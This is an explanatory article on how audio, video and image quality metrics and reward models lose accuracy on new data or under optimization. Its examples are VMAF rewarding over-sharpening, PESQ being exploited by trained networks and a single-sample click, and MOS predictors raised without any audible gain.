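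Part of the problem is a conflict between fidelity and realism, which Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli analyzed in 2018. Fidelity is closeness to the original picture. Realism means that the result looks like a real photograph, whether or not it is the right one. Suppose a blurred picture could have come from two equally likely originals, one with a white line in the left pixel, (1, 0), and one with the line in the right pixel, (0, 1). A restorer that picks one at random always produces a realistic line, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A restorer that outputs the average, (0.5, 0.5), always has a squared error of 0.5, so it is better on fidelity even though it produces a gray smear that is in neither original.

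Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between fidelity and realism is general. Once a restoration method has extracted all it can from its input, it can improve one only by giving up some of the other. PSNR measures only fidelity, so it favors blurry output. This mattered less for older methods, since none of them could produce convincing detail and a higher PSNR mostly meant less blur. PIPAL's raters preferred ESRGAN even though they judged similarity to the original and not just realism.

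### Neural codecs that the old metrics can judge

Metrics can still work well on video compressed by neural networks. *Evaluating Video Quality Metrics for Neural and Traditional Codecs using 4K/UHD-1 Videos*, a study from Technische Universität Ilmenau and RWTH Aachen, compared two conventional codecs, AV1 and VVC, with two neural ones from Microsoft's DCVC family. It used 216 sequences from six source videos and kept the ratings of 26 viewers. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* reports that VMAF and VMAF NEG, a variant that ignores gains from image enhancement, both correlated at about 0.9 with the ratings. The correlation was no lower for the neural codecs, and no metric consistently over- or underrated them.

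The DCVC codecs still predict each frame from earlier ones, as conventional codecs do, and their typical fault is a loss of sharpness, which VMAF's training had covered. Codecs that synthesize detail are harder to score. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Mislead* describes tests of one such codec, from the company Deep Render. Its estimated data saving over a conventional codec at equal quality was 45% based on viewers' ratings and 3% based on VMAF.

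*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* tested 15 metrics against human ratings of compressed images, including images compressed with JPEG AI, a neural standard for still images. According to Streaming Learning Center, VMAF's rank correlation within a codec averaged 0.928 but was 0.899 for JPEG AI, and PSNR's fell from 0.930 to 0.859. VMAF NEG's rose from 0.936 to 0.963, the highest of all 15. The study also concluded that most metrics overestimated JPEG AI's quality. A metric that overrates all of a codec's images by the same amount still ranks them in the same order, so its correlation within that codec doesn't change. The error matters when someone compares JPEG AI with another codec, which is usually why they ran the metric.

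If a metric already computes the relevant features and only weights them wrongly, retraining it on new ratings can fix it. A Microsoft study, *Full Reference Video Quality Assessment for Machine Learning-Based Video Codecs*, collected ratings of 810 clips from conventional and neural codecs. It measured how well metrics ranked the codecs, using a rank correlation that treats codecs as tied when their ratings are too close to separate. The highest achievable value was 0.975. PSNR scored 0.82, a version of VMAF retrained on these clips scored 0.90, and the study's own neural metric scored 0.93. VMAF's hand-built features seem to have held most of the information needed to rank the codecs.

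### MOS predictors on new listening tests

Networks that predict a MOS without an original to compare against face an extra difficulty, because the raters and instructions change between listening tests along with the sounds. In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained predictors on speech from 187 English speech synthesis and voice conversion systems, with eight ratings per clip. They then applied the predictors to three other tests, both unchanged and after fine-tuning on a third of the new test's data. The table gives the rank correlation on single clips for one of their better predictors, built on wav2vec2, a network pretrained on unlabeled speech.

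| Listening test | Main difference from training | Unchanged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training test | Some new systems, speakers and texts | 0.87 | – |
| Blizzard Challenge 2019 | Chinese speech | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Synthesizer comparison, 2018 | Japanese speech | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Raters judged "human or machine" | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The absolute scores were much less accurate than the ranking. On the Chinese clips, the unchanged predictor missed the true MOS by about 1.9 points (root mean square) on a five-point scale, mostly by scoring too low. Fine-tuning cut that error to 0.6. The ASVspoof figures stay low partly because most of those clips had only one rating, which no predictor could match reliably.

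*MOS-Bench* (2024) argues that MOS predictors did well in the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge mostly because the test clips resembled the training clips, and that the 2023 contest showed how poorly they generalized to other data. The paper then tests predictors from eight training sets on 17 test sets.

DNSMOS had a similar drop early on. Its first version's rankings of noise suppressors had a 0.94 correlation with human rankings. The next year's contest added other languages, emotional speech and singing, and there Reddy and colleagues measured 0.65 overall, 0.51 for tonal languages and 0.36 for singing. They raised the overall figure to 0.90 without new ratings by retraining the network on a blend of the human ratings and its own earlier predictions, which smooths out noise in the ratings. They compared several blends on the same contest data, so the 0.90 is probably slightly too high. Singing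 reached only about 0.6 with most blends.

### Reward models on translated and reworded text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how often a small open reward model scored the English summary that people had preferred higher than its alternative. They then machine-translated the texts into French, Spanish and German.

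| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 50%, so translating both the prompts and the responses removed about a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing. Translating the responses caused most of the drop. One likely reason is that both responses share a prompt, so an odd prompt tends to shift both scores by a similar amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. Translation errors may also have made some of the better summaries worse, in which case part of the drop isn't due to errors by the reward model.

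In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, from paraphrases and typos to extra quotation marks. They tested ten top-ranked reward models. Both small and large models lost accuracy, sometimes falling below 50%.

In RewardBench's math problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently been using the box as evidence of correctness, just as PESQ uses a close match to the original waveform as evidence of quality.

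Many of the alterations are artificial. Another test, for example, adds "# bad" after each line of working code, which no ordinary policy does. Paraphrase is more realistic and did less damage. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way lost 5 points of accuracy on paraphrased chat pairs and about 16 on average under the other changes. They then trained a second model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on chat dropped about half as much on average, and it also held up better under changes it had not been trained on. However, its accuracy on the unaltered pairs was 90.5%, compared with 93.6% for the first model.

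### What makes a shift harmful

The largest errors tend to come from new systems. When Cooper and colleagues tested their fine-tuned predictors on the Chinese and ASVspoof data, clips from systems absent from training always had significantly larger errors, while new texts seldom made a difference. But new systems usually caused no extra error in the Japanese test, where they were new combinations of components that had appeared separately in training. The DCVC codecs fit this pattern too, since their faults were familiar even though the systems were new.

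This pattern is worrying for reward models because the policy changes throughout training. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on other systems' responses can be much less accurate on the policy's own, even before optimization starts.

A metric's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle new distortions. In PIPAL, IFC was the best metric on images from networks trained for high PSNR, but it fell behind most of the others on images from GANs. Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that output a score directly, and the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

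The reward model's confidence is not a much better warning. LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted increasing numbers of random words in the responses. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than the confidence implied by the score gap, so the reward model was overconfident. Confidence fell to match accuracy only once the text was close to nonsense. A policy that drifts gradually from familiar responses will pass through the overconfident region first. LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the size of the two scores. Given one translated and one English example, that method would pick out the translated one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

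Fresh human ratings are more dependable, and not many are needed. The fine-tuning that raised the correlation on Chinese speech from 0.56 to 0.84 used about 450 clips. But the rated clips have to include output from the new systems. After that fine-tuning, the mean squared error was 0.36 over the whole Chinese test and 0.87 on clips from systems still missing from the predictor's training data.

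## How a video metric came to reward over-sharpening

The metrics in the previous section became inaccurate without anyone trying to raise their scores, but engineers found a fault in VMAF, Netflix's video metric, while tuning encoders and filters to score higher on it. Sharpening a picture or stretching its contrast could raise the score well past the point where viewers saw any benefit. We can trace the fault to particular terms in two formulas because Netflix publishes VMAF's code and Zhi Li, a Netflix engineer, wrote a detailed memo about the problem.

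### What VMAF computes

VMAF compares each frame of a processed video with the same frame of the original. Its models use six numbers per frame, according to *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, the documentation for a measurement tool from Moscow State University. Four of the numbers are visual information fidelity (VIF) scores, one for each of four scales from fine to coarse. VIF estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still get from the processed frame. The fifth number comes from the detail loss metric (DLM), which estimates how much of the original's detail survives. The sixth measures motion, or how much the picture changes from one frame to the next.

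A support vector regressor fitted to viewers' ratings combines the six numbers into one score. The software then clips this score to between 0 and 100, and engineers usually average the frame scores to rate a whole video. *SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment* (Bampis, Li and Bovik, 2018) points out that this design makes limited use of changes over time. VMAF therefore has to rely on VIF and DLM for most of what it can detect.

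*On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020) explains that Netflix designed VMAF for professionally made films and shows that had been damaged by compression and scaling. Both mostly remove detail, which affected what the regressor could learn.

### The gain term in VIF

VIF treats a picture as a signal that reaches the viewer through a noisy channel. The original passes only through the viewer's visual system, which adds some noise. The processed version passes through the codec and then the visual system. VIF is the information the viewer receives from the processed version divided by the information the viewer receives from the original.

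In each small region, VIF models the processed picture as g times the original plus random noise. The gain g is the covariance between original and processed pixels divided by the variance of the original, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. Any change that the slope can't account for counts as added noise. Write S for the variance of the original signal divided by the variance of the visual system's noise, and v for the variance of the added noise divided by that same visual noise. At each scale,

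VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S/(1 + v)) / Σ log₂(1 + S)

where both sums run over all the regions of the frame.

A perfect copy has g = 1 and v = 0, so the two sums are equal and VIF is 1. Compression usually lowers g and adds noise. In a region with S = 10, g = 0.8 and v = 1, the ratio is log₂(4.2)/log₂(11), or 0.60.

Suppose someone multiplies the contrast of the original by 1.5 and adds no noise. Then g = 1.5 and v = 0, and the ratio is log₂(23.5)/log₂(11), or 1.32, so the altered picture scores higher than a perfect copy.

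The information theory is sound. A stronger signal is easier to pick out from a fixed amount of noise, and a viewer may well see faint texture better at higher contrast. But the formula contains no point at which contrast becomes excessive. At g = 3 the ratio is 1.88, although few people would want to watch a film at three times its original contrast. Higher contrast can also offset damage in the score. A region scores higher than a perfect copy whenever g² is greater than 1 + v, so at g = 1.5 the processing can add noise with nearly 1.25 times the variance of the visual system's own noise and still beat a perfect copy.

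### The exception in the detail loss metric

DLM converts the original and processed frames into wavelet coefficients, numbers each recording the detail at one place, scale and direction. It then splits each coefficient of the processed frame into two parts. The restored part lies between zero and the original's value, and the additive part is the rest. DLM is roughly the total strength of the restored parts divided by the total strength of the original, so under this rule alone it could never exceed 1.

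But DLM makes an exception for contrast enhancement. If the horizontal and vertical detail at some point have grown in nearly the same proportion, DLM counts the processed coefficients in full as restored. (It converts the ratio of the two into an angle, which must differ by less than one degree between the original and processed frames.) For example, if the original coefficients are 4 and 3 and the processed ones are 6 and 4.5, their ratio hasn't changed, so DLM counts 6 and 4.5 instead of 4 and 3, and the result can rise above 1. Li describes sharpening as a local contrast boost, so it can trigger the exception too.

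VMAF took DLM from an image metric but left out that metric's separate measure of additive impairments. The image metric measured the two separately on the theory that people react differently to lost detail and to added faults.

The regressor could in principle have corrected for this by learning that feature values above 1 are sometimes bad. But compression and scaling push both features below 1, so training gave it little opportunity to learn this. Higher values meant better pictures within the training range, and the regressor's output kept rising beyond that range. False texture caused the same kind of error in the earlier regression example.

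### Li's measurements

Li tested the effect on the first frame of Akiyo, a standard test clip of only 352 by 288 pixels, with the final clipping switched off. Li sharpened one copy of the frame with an unsharp mask, a common sharpening filter, and increased the contrast of another with histogram equalization, which spreads out the brightness levels. Li also compressed the clip with libaom, the reference encoder for AV1, once normally and once in a mode that Google had added to raise VMAF. The last column gives scores from the corrected version of VMAF that Li proposed in the same memo.

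| Frame | VIF, finest scale | DLM | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 0.76 | 1.07 | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalized | 1.05 | 1.17 | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed, normal mode | 0.80 | 0.99 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed, tuned for VMAF | 0.71 | 1.04 | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The histogram-equalized frame has VIF values above 1 at all four scales, as the formula predicts. But the sharpened frame's VIF is below 1 at every scale, so its extra 14.6 points must have come through DLM. Limiting g to 1 lowers the finest-scale VIF from 0.76 to 0.68, which shows that sharpening did raise g above 1 in some places. However, it also changed pixels in ways that weren't proportional to the original. VIF treats those changes as noise, and they outweighed the gain. The encode tuned for VMAF shows the same pattern, so correcting VIF alone would have left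 codec developers able to get most of the extra score.

The metric clips scores at 100 by default, which hides a score of 144 that would make most engineers suspicious. With clipping on, both altered frames and the tuned encode score exactly 100.

Google's mode works largely by sharpening each frame before compressing it. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov et al., 2021) cites the mode's developers as reporting that such preprocessing cut the data needed for a given VMAF score by 37.91%. Using VMAF to guide the encoder's decisions about where to allocate data saved only 4.69%. So most of the apparent compression gain came from a filter that could run before any encoder.

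Engineers who know what raises a VMAF score can exploit the metric without running it. StreamingMeme, a news aggregator for the streaming industry, describes a VMAF mode for another AV1 encoder, SVT-AV1, that sharpens frames by a fixed recipe without computing VMAF during encoding. The recipe sharpens noisy frames less to limit side effects.

Li's figures come from one frame of one clip, and the memo includes no viewer ratings of the altered frames. It also omits the file sizes of the two encodes, which may differ even though both used the same quality setting. The figures are good evidence for the mechanism, but only weakly show how large the effect is in practice.

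### The no-enhancement-gain version

Netflix released Li's correction, called "no enhancement gain" (NEG), in July 2020. In VIF, it caps g at 1. In DLM, it keeps the contrast exception from crediting a frame with more detail than the original has. Engineers can set either limit above 1 to give partial credit for enhancement. The regressor stays the same.

The two altered frames then fall to 85.3 and 78.7. In the encoder comparison, normal mode now leads by nearly six points, after trailing by almost ten.

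NEG cancels the bonus for enhancement and, in effect, scores enhancement as mild damage. In the memo, enhanced frames score below the original, although Fora Soft, a video software company, describes NEG's limits as pinning their features to "equal" with it. The sharpened frame has not been through a codec, yet it scores 12 points below an exact copy and 8 below the normally compressed frame. Li also tried a frame with a linear increase in contrast. Under NEG its VIF values returned to between 0.98 and 1.00, but DLM fell to 0.96 and the total to 88.0. This is probably because the contrast that DLM no longer counts as restored detail now counts as an addition, which the formula treats as masking the detail underneath. Viewers might or might not agree that the enhanced picture is worse, depending on the picture and the strength of the filter.

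To check that NEG did no harm elsewhere, Li compared both versions of VMAF with viewers' ratings on two collections, one with compression and scaling damage and one with compression only. NEG's scores were 1 to 3 points lower, and the correlations hardly changed. That is reassuring for anyone measuring ordinary encodes, but neither collection was built to include enhanced video, so the comparison doesn't test whether NEG judges it correctly. The result also shows why ordinary validation hadn't exposed the fault, since on clips like these a version that rewards over-sharpening agrees with viewers about as well as one that penalizes it.

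### Searching for higher scores

Siniukov and colleagues tried to raise VMAF as much as they could by filtering videos. They cite a 2019 study by Zvezdakova and others that raised it by 5 to 6% with histogram equalization and unsharp masking. For their own tests, they gathered 618 full-HD videos, including professional footage, amateur recordings and computer graphics, and applied many kinds of filter. They chose each filter's parameters for the highest VMAF using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far.

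The most effective filter was an adaptive form of histogram equalization called CLAHE, which adjusts contrast separately in different parts of the picture. Its median gain was 50.2%, and its largest was 218.8%. Plain histogram equalization, with no settings to tune, still raised a quarter of the videos by 37.9% or more. (These figures count a video as a zero gain if the filter lowered its score, since someone trying to raise VMAF would just keep the original.)

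Gains this large appear only in scores that haven't been clipped at 100, because an unaltered copy already scores about 100. But a compressed clip that scores 80 can gain up to 25% before it reaches that ceiling, more than enough to change the outcome of most codec comparisons. When Siniukov and colleagues added compression with x265, a widely used encoder, the gains from filtering persisted and were generally larger at high data rates.

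In an online test, 114 participants then compared versions of six videos in pairs and chose the one with better visual quality, giving 1,584 responses. Each video had an original version and five filtered ones, whose VMAF scores were 46% higher on average. Participants chose the original in 58.3% of its direct comparisons with filtered versions.

If participants saw all the pairs equally often, about 528 responses involved an original. The 95% interval around 58.3% would then run from 54% to 63%, without accounting for each person answering several questions. That suggests a real but small preference for the originals. Siniukov and colleagues take the result to mean that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. But 58.3% could also be an average over filters that viewers liked and filters they disliked, as the ranking of the versions suggests.

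Viewers ranked the version filtered with Drago's tone mapping highest of the six, and the one filtered with a combination of unsharp masking and gamma correction (a brightness adjustment) lowest. Yet the two filters raised VMAF by similar amounts, 37.0% and 34.6% on average, so an engineer could not have told from these gains alone which version viewers liked best and which they liked least.

NEG was harder to exploit. The most effective filter, again gamma correction with unsharp masking, raised its score by 5.93% on average and by 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% on 15 of 22 videos. Siniukov and colleagues judged that videos tuned for NEG looked better than those tuned for standard VMAF, but they did not have a panel of viewers rate the videos.

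The VIF formula suggests how a score with a cap can still rise. Suppose compression lowers g to 0.8 in a region with S = 10, without adding noise, so that VIF is 0.83. Boosting the contrast by a quarter before compression brings both g and VIF back to 1. The cap has no effect because g never exceeds it. The boost may be an improvement, since the viewer sees something closer to the original. The cap only blocks credit for going beyond the original, so it can't distinguish a useful correction from a trick that stays within the limit.

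### Cheating or improvement

Whether a higher score from sharpening is fraudulent depends on what the score is for. Li accepts that enhancement can improve a picture "if applied properly". PSNR and SSIM scores fall with any change from the original, but VMAF scores could rise when a filter restores crispness lost in scaling. Li objects that VMAF overestimates quality when people overuse such filters, and that the higher scores make codecs harder to compare.

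The case for removing credit for sharpening is strong in codec comparisons. If codec A includes a sharpening filter and codec B doesn't, anyone who likes the result can put the same filter in front of B. The sharpening is therefore no reason to switch to A, and a company relying on a score that includes it could buy the worse compressor. Fora Soft recommends NEG for comparing codecs, and standard VMAF for measuring what viewers will see when a company sharpens its video on purpose.

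People still disagree about how to judge the finished picture. One view is that only viewers' preferences matter, so a punchier image is better if they prefer it. The other is that a streaming service should deliver what the filmmaker made. Li told The VideoVerse, a podcast, that Netflix wants to preserve the creative intent of its films and shows, with film grain a priority. On this view, removing the grain would be an error even though some viewers would probably call the picture cleaner without it.

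The tone-mapping result shows that the two standards can conflict. Siniukov and colleagues concluded from it that viewers tend to choose the most attractive image, so a fair test also needs a full-reference metric to check similarity to the original. When people compare two versions without being asked about the original, their ratings measure appeal and can't settle which version is more faithful. The PIPAL raters were asked to judge similarity, so their ratings came closer to measuring fidelity.

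Standard VMAF measures neither fidelity to the original nor viewer preference well. It gave its highest scores to frames that had moved away from the original, and the filters that viewers liked most and least raised its scores by similar amounts. People who disagree about whether sharpening is legitimate can still agree that a metric shouldn't reward unlimited amounts of it.

A similar question comes up when people rate written answers. Headings, a confident tone and extra length can make an answer more attractive without making it more correct, and a developer can add them to almost any model's output, much as an engineer can put a sharpening filter in front of any encoder. Someone comparing what two models know would want to exclude that effect, while someone comparing two finished products might keep part of it, because clear formatting helps readers. A reward model trained on people's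 choices can learn to score these features highly without learning that too much of them makes an answer worse, if its training pairs seldom include answers that overdo them.

The NEG correction is harder to apply to written answers. In video, g = 1 marks the contrast of the original, so Li had a natural place to set the limit. Answer length and the number of headings have no comparable reference value. A developer who wants to cap the credit for style has to choose the limit by judgment, and the right limit will vary from prompt to prompt. It can also vary between readers who ask the same question, since one may want a single line and another a tutorial.

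Style can also affect how raters judge substance. A reader may prefer a polished answer because the polish hides a mistake, and new raters would then misjudge it too. Viewers who dislike an over-sharpened picture, by contrast, can see what is wrong with it. In the VMAF study, a modest panel was enough to show that higher scores didn't mean better pictures.

### VMAF v1

For almost six years, NEG was an option that engineers had to select. Netflix released a new generation of models, VMAF v1, in June 2026, according to its code repository. Fora Soft, citing Netflix's announcement, reports that v1 has the enhancement limit on by default and needs no separate NEG model. It also reports that v1 drops VIF and uses the measure of additive impairments that earlier versions left out. Netflix has therefore changed which features the metric uses as well as capping them, which is a more thorough repair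 than most exploited metrics get.

The older models are still available, and Fora Soft reports that most tools used them in 2026. An engineer who runs one of those tools with its default settings will see higher scores for over-sharpened video.

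## What happens when speech systems are trained to raise their quality scores

A neural network that cleans up speech has millions of parameters, compared with the few settings of the filters that raised VMAF, and training can adjust all of them toward a higher score. Researchers have run listening tests on speech optimized in three ways: with PESQ as the only target, with PESQ as one part of a larger training loss, and with the scores of four MOS predictors raised together on finished recordings. The targeted scores usually rose a lot, while listeners heard anything from severe damage to no difference.

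### PESQ as the only target

The speech enhancement network that scored 3.82 on PESQ was one of three that de Oliveira and colleagues trained for the same experiment. All three had the same design, with about 30 million weights, and learned from VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of clean speech with noise added. The first minimized the squared difference between its output and the clean recording. The second, named the PESQetarian, maximized PESQ. Because PESQ has no usable gradient, they trained with torch-pesq, a rewritten version that has one. For the third, they combined PESQ with a term that rewarded distortion, to learn how bad speech could get while still scoring well.

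| Output | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | DNSMOS | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 | 2.06 | 8.5% |
| Trained on PESQ and distortion | 3.26 | 1.44 | −70.6 | 1.70 | 60.4% |

The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the energy of the speech in the output with the energy of everything else. The PESQetarian's output had a ratio of −19.8 decibels, which means it had nearly 100 times as much energy in distortion as in speech. Yet an automatic speech recognizer made only slightly more mistakes on it than on the noisy recordings, so a test of intelligibility alone would not have revealed the problem.

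For the listening test, ten audio experts rated ten random clips from 0 to 100. They heard each clip in five unlabeled versions: the clean original, the noisy recording and the output of each of the three networks. They rated both PESQ-trained networks below the noisy recording, and the PESQetarian lowest, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. Ten clips is a small sample, but POLQA and DNSMOS also scored both networks below the noisy recording. The order of the bottom two is less informative, because the other PESQ-trained network's worst fault was removed before the test. Its output began with a click so loud that nobody could have heard the speech after it, so de Oliveira and colleagues cut the first half second and the lowest frequencies from every clip.

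PESQ gives its top score to the clean recording itself, so a better solution existed. To see whether an optimizer would find it, de Oliveira and colleagues dropped the network and adjusted the audio of six noisy recordings directly. Over 25,000 steps, they changed the individual samples (16,000 numbers for each second of sound) in whatever direction improved the torch-pesq score against the clean version. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 8.5 decibels to 0.5. The resulting audio was distorted, and its noise was louder than before. The optimizer used the clean recording only through the metric, and following the metric's gradient did not lead to that recording.

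On some of the six recordings, the real PESQ score eventually began to fall while the score from torch-pesq, its imitation, kept improving. The optimizer had started to exploit small differences between the two. Training on an imitation of a metric can therefore go wrong in two ways, because the imitation can differ from the metric and the metric can differ from listeners' judgments.

### The click trick

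The click at the start of the third network's output accounted for much of its PESQ score. De Oliveira and colleagues reproduced the effect without any network. They replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with the number 666 and left the rest, including the noise, unchanged. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public VoiceBank-DEMAND leaderboard in June 2024.

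The code of torch-pesq shows why a single extreme sample can make the metric severely underestimate noise. To match the loudness of two recordings, the metric estimates the power of each by adding up the squares of its samples, so one extreme value can dominate the total. Suppose a clip has 50,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to 125. Changing the first sample to 50 adds another 2,500, which makes the estimated power 21 times the true figure. The metric then corrects for loudness that isn't there, gets the level of the whole recording wrong, and underestimates the noise.

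The metric does not register the click itself, which ought to count as a glaring error. It compares recordings in short overlapping pieces, and it fades each piece in and out by multiplying it by a Hann window, a bell-shaped curve that starts at exactly zero. The click is the first sample of the first piece, so the metric multiplies it by zero before the comparison begins, but after the click has already distorted the level.

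The ITU's guide to using PESQ recommends at least half a second of silence at the start and end of a recording, so the click breaks the instructions. But the software doesn't enforce them, and a network isn't given them during training. De Oliveira and colleagues also found that torch-pesq became almost immune to the click when they estimated the power from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. Its scores still correlated at 0.973 with PESQ. The change doesn't stop the PESQetarian, which reached an even higher score by other means. The researchers add that the loopholes a network finds depend on the weights in the loss and on its random starting point. A single training run that finds no loophole is therefore weak evidence that a metric has none.

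### PESQ as one term among several

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to a loss that measures distance from the clean recording, which should stop the network from producing clicks and whistles. Two years later, some of the same researchers tested this practice in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, September 2026). They compared versions of two published systems with and without a PESQ term.

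The first system, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion model that turns a noisy recording into a clean one in many small steps. Its developers had released three versions, each with a different weight on the PESQ term. Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of outputs in a soundproof booth and chose the one that sounded better. The metric scores below are for VoiceBank-DEMAND, the dataset used to train the systems.

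| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio (dB) | Listeners' Bradley-Terry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 4.32 | 19.4 | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 13.2 | 0.371 |
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 4.22 | 7.7 | 0.095 |

Each version's share is e raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry score, divided by the sum of these values for all three versions. Listeners should therefore prefer the version without PESQ to the high-weight version 85% of the time (0.534/0.629), and to the middle version 59% of the time.

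PESQ ranked the three versions in exactly the opposite order to the listeners. The size of the PESQ gain also didn't predict the size of the harm. Adding a PESQ term at the middle weight raised the score by 0.65 and slightly reduced listeners' preference. Moving to the highest weight raised the score by only 0.17 more, but preference fell sharply. An even smaller weight than the middle one might do some good, and this experiment can't rule that out because it tested only two weights above zero.

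The second system, SEMamba, uses a separate network that learns to imitate PESQ during training. The term raised PESQ only slightly on VoiceBank-DEMAND, from 3.35 to 3.42. Over the whole experiment, listeners still preferred the version without the term, and the preference was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

The gap widened when De Oliveira and colleagues tested the systems on EARS-WHAM, a harder collection that neither had seen in training. On familiar recordings, listeners found SEMamba, and SB-SGMSE+ at the middle weight, about as good with the PESQ term as without it. On EARS-WHAM, the versions without PESQ won about 15 percentage points more of their comparisons, for both systems. The PESQ term did not even raise SEMamba's PESQ score there, which was 2.16 with the term and 2.21 without it. The network that imitates PESQ had been trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND. Its average estimate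 for the PESQ-trained version was 0.08 below the real PESQ score on that collection and 0.41 below it on EARS-WHAM.

Readers of speech papers could easily miss this, because many papers report PESQ alongside three "composite" scores that predict how people would rate the speech, the background and the overall quality. Each composite is a weighted sum of several measures, including PESQ. In this experiment's data, PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variance of the three sums. The composite for overall quality was 3.53 for the version listeners liked best and 4.33 for the one they liked least. When all four scores improve, the gains may mostly reflect the rise in PESQ.

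### Four predictors raised together

If a single metric is easy to fool, an obvious remedy is to use several at once and hope that they don't share the same errors. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested that idea in September 2026 without training a speech system at all. They took recordings that other people's systems had already cleaned and added a small signal to each one. Write x for the cleaned recording and z for the added signal. For each recording separately, they searched for the z that minimizes

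(1 − λ) · D(x + z, x) − λ · (average predicted MOS of x + z)

D measures the distance between the two waveforms and between their spectrograms, and λ sets how much weight a higher score gets relative to staying close to x. The predicted MOS is the average score from DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, four networks that don't need a clean original for comparison. The search starts from faint random noise and takes 500 steps, each following the predictors' gradient.

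The recordings came from the URGENT 2026 Challenge, a public contest for speech enhancement systems. Ochiai and colleagues modified the output of the six finalists and the organizers' baseline on 1,023 test recordings. The table shows the smallest and largest change among the seven systems. Distill-MOS is a fifth predictor that the researchers left out of the optimization.

| Predictor | Change at λ = 0.005 | Change at λ = 0.05 |
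|---|---|---|
| NISQA | +1.04 to +1.31 | +1.67 to +2.06 |
| DNSMOS | +0.24 to +0.52 | +0.50 to +0.75 |
| UTMOS | +0.13 to +0.21 | +0.47 to +0.69 |
| SCOREQ | +0.12 to +0.20 | +0.28 to +0.46 |
| Distill-MOS (not optimized) | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 |

Scores from all four target predictors rose on every system, while the fifth predictor's score hardly changed. NISQA accounted for more than half of the total rise in every case, so the four predictors constrained each other less than their number implies. In a separate benchmark that may explain this, *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) trained a small network to adjust a compressed representation of speech to raise its scores. A clip counted as a success if its score rose by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure got worse. The success rate was 90% for NISQA, 14% for DNSMOS and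 6% for UTMOS.

Ochiai and colleagues then ran a MUSHRA test on two of the seven systems. Twelve people who work on speech processing took part, and one was excluded for failing to recognize the hidden reference. At the smaller λ, the remaining eleven rated the two systems' modified recordings 0.22 and 0.65 points below the originals on the 100-point scale. At the larger λ, which was applied to only one system, the difference was 1.20 points. All three 95% intervals include zero, so the listeners may have heard no change. They could hear a difference between the two systems' original recordings, which they rated 8.5 points apart.

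The test covered only ten English recordings, and expert listeners may notice different things from ordinary ones. The test could have missed a small improvement, but the predicted improvement was large. At the larger λ, the tested system's four predicted scores rose by an average of 0.87 on a five-point scale. If the two scales were linearly related, that would be about 22 MUSHRA points, whereas the upper end of the interval for the same condition is 2.6.

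### Climbing a challenge ranking

Researchers copy methods that do well in contests, so inflated scores can mislead people who never use the metric themselves. This was a practical concern in URGENT 2026 because the organizers used automatic metrics to choose which six of the 23 entries went on to the listening test that decided the final order (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*).

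Ochiai and colleagues recalculated the automatic ranking on the contest's public test set, replacing one system at a time with its modified version. The ranking averages four groups of metrics, one of which consists of the predictors they had optimized. Even so, the baseline rose from 13th place to 7th at the smaller λ and to 6th at the larger one, which would have put it into the listening test in place of a contestant. The system in 6th place rose to 3rd at the smaller λ. The top two systems kept their places.

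Using several predictors did protect the ranking against a cruder attempt, in which Ochiai and colleagues raised DNSMOS alone. The baseline's DNSMOS score rose by as much as 0.88, but most of its other predicted scores fell. It stayed in 13th place at the smaller λ and dropped to 15th at the larger one. The protection fails once a contestant knows which predictors count and optimizes all of them, so the researchers advise organizers to keep the list secret.

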